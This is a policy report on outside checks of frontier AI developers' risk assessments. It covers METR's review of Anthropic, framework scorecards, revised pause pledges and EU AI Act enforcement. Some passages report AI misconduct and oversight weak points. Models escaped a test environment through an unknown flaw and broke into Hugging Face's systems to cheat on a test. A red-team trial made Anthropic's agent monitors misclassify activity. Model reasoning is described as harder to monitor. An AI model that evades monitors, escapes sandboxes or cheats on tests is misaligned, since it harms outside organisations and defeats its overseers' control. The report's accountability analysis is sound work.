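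Checks on whether companies follow their own rules are the least developed. The Code requires each company to check its own compliance with its Framework every year and to record any departures and the reasons for them. It requires outside assurance only "as appropriate". Illinois's SB 315 goes further. As Charnock and colleagues point out, it requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. An outside audit would be most valuable for this kind of check, because a company that broke its own rules has a reason to play down the breach.

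### METR's reviews of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though it gave METR more access than METR had expected.

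Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and gradable results, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The public figures therefore make some acceleration likely, but they can't establish that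 the pace has doubled. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa explains that this gain might do little for the company's overall pace because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

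METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's own calculation gave 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

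Anthropic's public statement left out how close its estimate was to the company's threshold, which was the most important thing for readers to know. Anthropic could fairly reply that the statement matched its best estimate, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published its reviews, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

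#### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence was redacted, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it shows.

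Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could spread the danger. But those methods are also commercially valuable to Anthropic, which decided what to remove from a review of itself. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes a similar arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies approved what unpublished evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

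A regulator could see information that companies don't make public. Signatories to the Code have to give the AI Office some of this information when they report new techniques and their plans for using AI in development. The AI Office could then judge whether a company's public account was misleading without revealing the company's methods to competitors.

Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. An evaluator who works by invitation can report this, as METR did, but can't insist on completing the check.

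METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator can therefore depend on a company even if it takes no money from it. On its website, METR lists past partnerships with five large developers and says it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Because so few organisations are qualified, the regulator may rely on the same experts as the companies it supervises.

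### Putting assessors inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to its staff's. Regulators already place inspectors on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The main attraction is that evaluators could see how a company uses its models internally. Some risks depend on this use, and testing a model over the internet doesn't reveal it.

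In a March 2026 trial, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single software setting caused the systems to misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. An outsider without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably have missed this.

A later visit to OpenAI was more limited. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days there investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators in place before an incident could start sooner, because they would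 know the systems and have their legal agreements ready.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised embedded access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that access has to come with expertise and tests that others can repeat.

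Companies have several reasons to object:

- **Secrecy.** Assessors may overhear conversations or learn methods that would help a competitor. Companies can supply the computers, restrict what leaves the building and require a waiting period before assessors join a rival. Some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.
- **Legal exposure.** Assessors may find evidence of wrongdoing that a court later orders them to disclose. If the scheme is voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on this risk while a more secretive competitor avoids it.
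- **Cost.** Companies have to provide staff time, and the few qualified evaluators have to give up other work, such as tests before release.

The argument about legal exposure supports making assessments compulsory, since every company would then face the same risk. Charnock and colleagues mention that contracts could let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. That would defeat much of the purpose of outside evaluation, because the public would mostly hear from companies with good results.

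They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Serious problems that the company didn't fix would go to its board or another oversight body. As the system matures, they would go to a government body if that failed. The METR review of Anthropic already met part of this standard, since METR could say where redactions mattered, but Anthropic's right to redact wasn't narrow, because it allowed the company to remove most of the best evidence.

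Martino Lena reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier companies. Public inspectors would be more independent than private evaluators if their access came from law and their pay from the public budget. They could also compare companies and act on evidence too sensitive to publish. The Commission can already demand documents and run its own evaluations of models, but a permanent team would notice problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

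Public teams would make the staffing problem worse, because the EU would need people who understand the technology as well as the companies' own researchers. Team members could also become too friendly with the company staff they see every day, though rotating them would help prevent this. Some companies would probably resist giving a foreign authority such close access to their methods. As a practical compromise, the EU could choose and pay private evaluators, who would report to the AI Office without needing the company's permission.

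### Judgement calls behind the results

Even an assessor with full access may overlook decisions that look purely technical. Martino Lena argues that many safety claims rest on value judgements, such as what counts as harmful, which errors are worse and when to stop testing. Under the Code, companies are expected to justify some of these choices, but they decide how much to explain and which other decisions to mention.

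An assessment's result can depend heavily on when the assessor decides to stop testing. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking scores were still rising when AISI's testing budget ran out. A company that stopped at a tenth of that budget could honestly report a lower score. More research might show how quickly scores rise with the budget, but somebody would still have to decide whether greater certainty justified more testing.

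When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the model's ability but avoids missing a dangerous one. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but Martino Lena objects that nothing in the document distinguished it from a technical detail. The same document reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, a decision that experts could dispute even if they agreed on every measurement. It relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment with what people want, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability.

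Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life cycle where such choices arise. Companies would record what they decided at each point and the principles behind it. The AI Office could compare these decisions across companies and over time, but would not dictate them. If four companies kept testing until scores levelled off and a fifth stopped at a fixed budget, the AI Office would know to question the fifth first.

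A company could fill in the list with stock phrases, and writing down a bad decision doesn't improve it. The list could also go out of date as testing methods change. But the AI Office could start with choices that companies have already disclosed, and demand a specific reason whenever one company's answer differed sharply from the others'. This would cost far less than placing a team in every company, and any team that was placed in one would have a list of decisions to examine.

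## What AI companies' assessments contain and whether they change decisions

Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) have published a safety framework, and outside experts consider most of these frameworks weak. The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts graded each company's written framework and, separately, the risk assessments it had carried out on its flagship model.

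| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The last four companies had no framework. Each panel member decided how much weight to give each indicator, so small differences between grades mean little.

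The three leading companies test versions of their models that don't refuse requests, give them tools, and bring in outside testers. But no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the panel graded, and almost none had an independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, too late to influence the decision to begin that use.

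### SaferAI's scores for 12 frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. The researchers, working at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, used 65 criteria grouped into four dimensions. They weighted the dimensions equally but gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

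Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for a practice the company doesn't mention, to 100%, for one it describes to the highest possible standard. A company that writes "we may consider" gets a lower score than one that writes "we will". Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others checked them for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

| Dimension | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
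|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and judging risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The last column gives the score a company would get if it copied the best practice found in any framework for each criterion.

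Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% on this. Some also described their security well. Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages on how it protects its models, including the encryption standards it uses.

The companies did much worse at saying how much risk they would accept. xAI set its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company gave a probability, so a reader can't tell whether a 1% chance of such a disaster would stop a release.

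Companies were just as vague about how well their safeguards must work. None scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed. Within risk treatment, companies scored lowest on protection against loss of control, with a median of 6%, where they mostly described research they hoped to do.

The gap between the median and the combined best practices is largest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies haven't adopted good governance methods that already exist in industries such as banking, while good ways to analyse AI risk may not exist yet. However, the combined score doesn't prove that a leading developer could adopt all the best practices, because for 16 of the 65 criteria the best score came from a company outside the five with the most capable models. Such a company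 may find it easy to make ambitious promises if it doesn't expect to build a dangerous model soon.

The scores have other limits. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a careful company that publishes little could score below a careless one that writes well. They also checked whether a company described a practice, not whether the practice was good, so a company could get credit for a capability threshold that was far too high to be useful. The criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the scoring. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

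Some rankings depend on the method. Meta finished one point above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, but the Future of Life Institute placed it lower. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI first and second. SaferAI's study also covers an older version of Anthropic's policy (2.2), and SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026.

The low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders can't predict what companies would do, or check afterwards whether they kept their commitments, than that companies control little of the risk. Anthropic's score of 34%, for example, doesn't mean that it controls a third of the risk.

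### Frameworks, international standards and the Code

Company frameworks and international standards have nearly opposite weaknesses. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk management standards such as ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894.

The companies had worked out details specific to frontier AI, including capability thresholds, a list of severe risks and when to run tests. Some also planned for outsiders to test their safeguards, a step the standards rarely mention. But the companies often didn't define risk, explain why they had chosen a threshold, or show how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most also left unclear whether the people responsible for managing risk would have enough resources.

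The standards cover these basics, and other industries have used them for decades. However, they are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and a company may release many models in that time. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, for example by keeping capability thresholds but requiring companies to link each one to an estimate of risk.

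The EU's Code of Practice draws heavily on what companies were already doing. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared company documents with the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They were looking for precedents rather than checking compliance, so a company could count as a precedent for a measure it only partly followed.

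The scores for the 12 frameworks suggest where the final Code goes furthest beyond what companies had promised:

- **Looking for new risks.** Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% for committing to search for unknown risks, and the others scored no more than 10%.
- **A separate risk officer.** Eight companies scored 0% for having an executive risk officer.
- **Freedom for outside evaluators.** All 12 companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with evaluators' findings.

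Experts who contributed to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also judged that companies' practices fell below the Code's standard, citing weak independent oversight and a lack of measurable thresholds.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework written mainly to follow the Code might look like. One of its risk tiers for hacking covers a model that can solve, half the time, challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing the model, the company would have to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities. These commitments are much easier to check than a promise to act if a model provides "meaningful uplift".

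But METR doesn't believe its example would reduce risks to an acceptable level. A company could adopt a clear, well-organised framework that follows the Code closely and still set its thresholds too high or choose safeguards that are too weak.

### How companies have revised their frameworks

Recent revisions have tended to cover more risks but weaken companies' promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold.

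Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models to the risks its framework covers. But Stelling and colleagues, who scored the 12 frameworks, found that version 3.0 was less precise than version 2.0. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of when AI would be speeding up AI research dangerously, while version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Version 3.0 also allows the company to justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models.

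xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places between its draft of February 2025 and its final framework of August 2025. It also dropped a commitment to have outside experts attack its safeguards. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly explained its changes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company had corrected a mistake or lowered its standards.

Anthropic made the most prominent change when it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, but it also gave the fullest explanation. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

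### Releases that companies restricted or stopped

Claude Mythos is the clearest evidence that testing can change a release. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute reports that some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic restricted access to the model, and in June it released a successor, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards. The assessment probably led to the restriction on Mythos, since that restriction closely matched the danger found in testing.

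Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 under an export-control directive, citing national security. Anthropic had judged the model safe enough to release with its safeguards, but the government overruled it. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. These cases show that governments will intervene over a model's capabilities, but they provide little evidence about whether companies follow their own frameworks.

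In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Of the company's recent decisions, this one comes closest to the logic of the Code, because Anthropic judged its safeguards inadequate and held back its models. Anthropic also had other reasons to be careful, since the suspension of Fable 5 had shown that the US government might stop a release itself. The pause applies only to general release, so Anthropic can still use new models for its own research.

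Companies have also released models despite worrying results. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, where developers usually report test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version of the framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds, though this doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4. OpenAI likewise released GPT-6 Astra after reporting that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

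### Anthropic's six-week training delay

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company had at the time. It wanted to protect the model's weights, the learned values needed to copy it, and to make the model more reliable at doing what people intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

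An assessment of some kind therefore played a part, but it concerned Anthropic's precautions and not test results from a dangerous model, since the next model didn't exist yet. Amodei also doesn't mention in his explanation the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Anthropic had announced meeting 20 days before the essay.

Amodei had already argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. He believed that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. He was also trying to influence legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presented his November essay as a second part to the September one. In the November essay, he describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as showing that it believes in the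 laws it wants. The delay probably reflects all these motives, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run will have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) puts the median effect at two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates it. The effect is small partly because the company's other research continues during the delay.

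Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since the delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The delay's main benefit may also be better security, which Lifland's estimate doesn't measure. To judge that benefit, outsiders would need to know what standard Anthropic set and whether it meets it before training begins.

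Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. They suggest that limits on how a company uses its models can affect the pace of AI progress more than the start date of a single training run does.

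### The argument over flexibility

Companies say they must be able to revise their frameworks because they are still learning. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and expects to update it as it learns more about risks and safeguards. For example, according to its separate safety roadmap, Anthropic had planned to explore isolated computer networks as a security measure, but early discussions left it doubtful that they would be feasible within one or two years. Holding a company to a plan it no longer thinks will work could divert money from better protection.

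Companies also argue that they can't hold themselves to strict limits that their competitors don't share. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this was Anthropic's main reason for the February 2026 revision. Amodei also argues that a careful company has more influence if it stays among the leading developers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. This is his own account, but competition for staff could plausibly spread good practices that are easy to copy. It is less likely to spread a practice as burdensome as a long pause.

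Critics reply that this flexibility protects companies' interests when safety becomes expensive. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his financial interests can't be fully aligned, and notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. Karpf also rejects the comparison between voluntary monitoring and bank supervision, because bank regulators can rely on serious government penalties. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute warn of a race to the bottom if each company is allowed to relax its rules when its competitors do.

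The companies have a strong case for flexible assessment methods but a weaker one for flexible risk limits. A company may need to replace an outdated hacking test every few months, but it can do that without changing how much damage it is willing to risk. If it changes the limit, it can publish the old and new versions with its reasons, as Anthropic largely did in February 2026.

Competition is harder for one company to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one, but only if other well-resourced companies, including those in China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. They haven't defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it.

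Amodei now wants a law that would require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Such a law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, at least among the companies it covers. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but expects its decisions to be contentious because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

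## How the European Union enforces the duty on frontier developers

The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls this a "hybrid enforcement model". The Commission gained its powers over models on 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had publicly used only the mildest of them, the request for information. Press reports suggested, however, it would soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

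### A year of duties without penalties

Providers of models with systemic risk have had to assess and reduce those risks since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't penalise a breach. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* explains that the extension gives them time to adapt those models.

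During the first year, the Commission could see only what companies chose to show it. This became awkward in spring 2026, after Anthropic discovered how good its Mythos model was at hacking, because European officials had to wait for companies to offer access to models that could threaten European networks. In May, KFGO quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had offered access, while talks with Anthropic were not far enough along to "speculate on potential access". According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, the Commission had not yet decided who in the EU institutions would use OpenAI's offer. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

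### What the Commission can do

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act and anything else it needs to judge compliance, as RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* sets out. For example, it could ask a signatory of the Code for the full test results behind a Model Report. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons. A company that ignores a first request does not immediately face a fine, but the Commission can send another and fine the company if it fails to answer that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

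Under Article 92, the AI Office can run its own tests of the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives two grounds: the company's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at Union level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Office can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

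Article 93 allows the Commission to require changes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* lists three kinds:

- The provider must take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the Union.
- The provider must reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
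- The provider must restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risk. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation before it can order stronger safeguards against such a risk. The third item doesn't require an evaluation, but a court would probably expect strong evidence before accepting the withdrawal of a major product. An AI Office that can't test models well would struggle to use the power most relevant to frontier AI.

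Before requiring a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can promise to change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could in principle be fined 15% of it. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The 3% ceiling is lower than the 6% in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms,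 and the 4% in its data protection law. But the Commission imposes AI Act fines itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement across 27 countries that has slowed data protection cases.

#### Stronger powers over products than over models

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It puts the AI Office in sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. These would normally include a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. When investigating such a system, officials can enter the company's premises in the Union, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

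Articles 91 to 93 contain no comparable right to inspect premises in a case about a model. This is odd, since the most serious risks usually come from the model. An inspection of a chatbot might turn up evidence about the model behind it, and the Omnibus lets officials use what they collect for the purposes of the AI Act. However, officials can enter premises only within the Union, and the leading American companies do much of their training and testing elsewhere.

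### The Code's legal status

Following the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, although some accounts suggest that it does. Such a presumption would require the authorities to treat the company as compliant unless they could show otherwise. Article 55(2) of the Act lets providers "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but grants the presumption only to providers that follow a European harmonised standard. This is a technical standard that EU standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Recital 41 of the Omnibus is not binding by itself, but it confirms that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

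The Code still has legal value. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and it promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. If a signatory followed every measure and its model still helped criminals attack a hospital, the company's adherence would count in its favour, but the Commission could conclude that it had failed to assess or reduce the risk properly.

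Before the Omnibus, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal decision. The Omnibus removed that option on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the relevant duties, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publish its assessment. The change makes it easier to adopt a revised code if the Commission wants to add risks or update the rules on testing. It also removes one way the Code might have gained greater legal force.

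The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but left the duties on frontier models and their dates alone.

### Who has signed

The Commission's list of signatories divides companies as follows:

- **The whole Code:** 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM and Cohere. The others are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.
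- **The Safety and Security chapter only:** xAI, which must show in other ways that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta is the most prominent Western developer that hasn't signed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing from the list.

The number of signatories is weak evidence of safety, because many are small companies and the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing also doesn't prove that a company has done what the Code requires. Mistral signed, but the Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that the company had published no safety framework. That isn't necessarily a breach, because the Code doesn't always require publication and the AI Office may have an unpublished document.

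A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has the same duties under Article 55. It must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means, perhaps by comparing its own safety framework with the Code measure by measure. It isn't bound by the Code's detailed deadlines, but it must still report serious incidents without undue delay. According to Christoph, the Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail.

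### From compliance talks to formal requests

In the first year, the AI Office mainly held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which staff discuss a company's practices with it and suggest better ways to assess and reduce risks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says they would continue, or even intensify, after August 2026. Formal powers are for cases where talking isn't enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the early supervision as very cooperative, based on his experience representing model providers.

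The Office also opened new channels for reports and complaints. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), people who work with a provider can use a secure whistleblower tool to report violations involving its models or systems. Businesses that build products on a model have their own channel for complaints about its provider. The general complaint tool covers only AI systems, so a member of the public can use it to complain about a chatbot but not directly about the model it runs on.

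On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that only some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions, and that the Commission had already been in close contact with others. The questions to the larger group concerned copyright, and went to companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. Mätzler likewise writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

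Virkkunen described four subjects that the safety questions covered:

- how companies protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

These are sensible places to start, because a company can write a good Framework and still neglect all four. They also concern facts that the Office can check, such as whether evaluators received a version of the model with few safeguards. Judging by Virkkunen's description, though, the Commission didn't ask companies in the first round to justify how much risk they accept, which is the central judgement in the Code. Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received the safety questions, so outsiders can't tell which developers the Commission was worried about.

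### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission gained its powers, OpenAI was testing its flagship model, Sol, and an unreleased model in what it believed was a secure environment. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during their own tests.

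The Commission learned of both sets of incidents before the public did. Euronext reported an official's statement that the two companies had informed the Commission privately and would send more details. The reporting system worked to some extent, but it depended on the companies noticing what their models had done and being willing to report it. Until 2 August, officials had no power to demand more.

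dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had used that power to request information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described a request for further details. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

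#### Does the Act apply?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models were being tested when they attacked outsiders. Lawyers disputed the Act's reach in October, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans take a broader view, arguing that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

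The research exemption is a much better defence for the unreleased model than for Sol. Sol was already a product, and Article 55 covers risks from developing or using a model as well as from placing it on the market. The Commission could also ask whether OpenAI properly reassessed Sol after the incident, without having to prove that the Act governed the original test. A serious incident can trigger a new assessment under the Code, and a model that has broken out of one environment might do so again when a customer connects it to the internet. The Commission's November questions about changes to risk assessments suggest it may take this approach.

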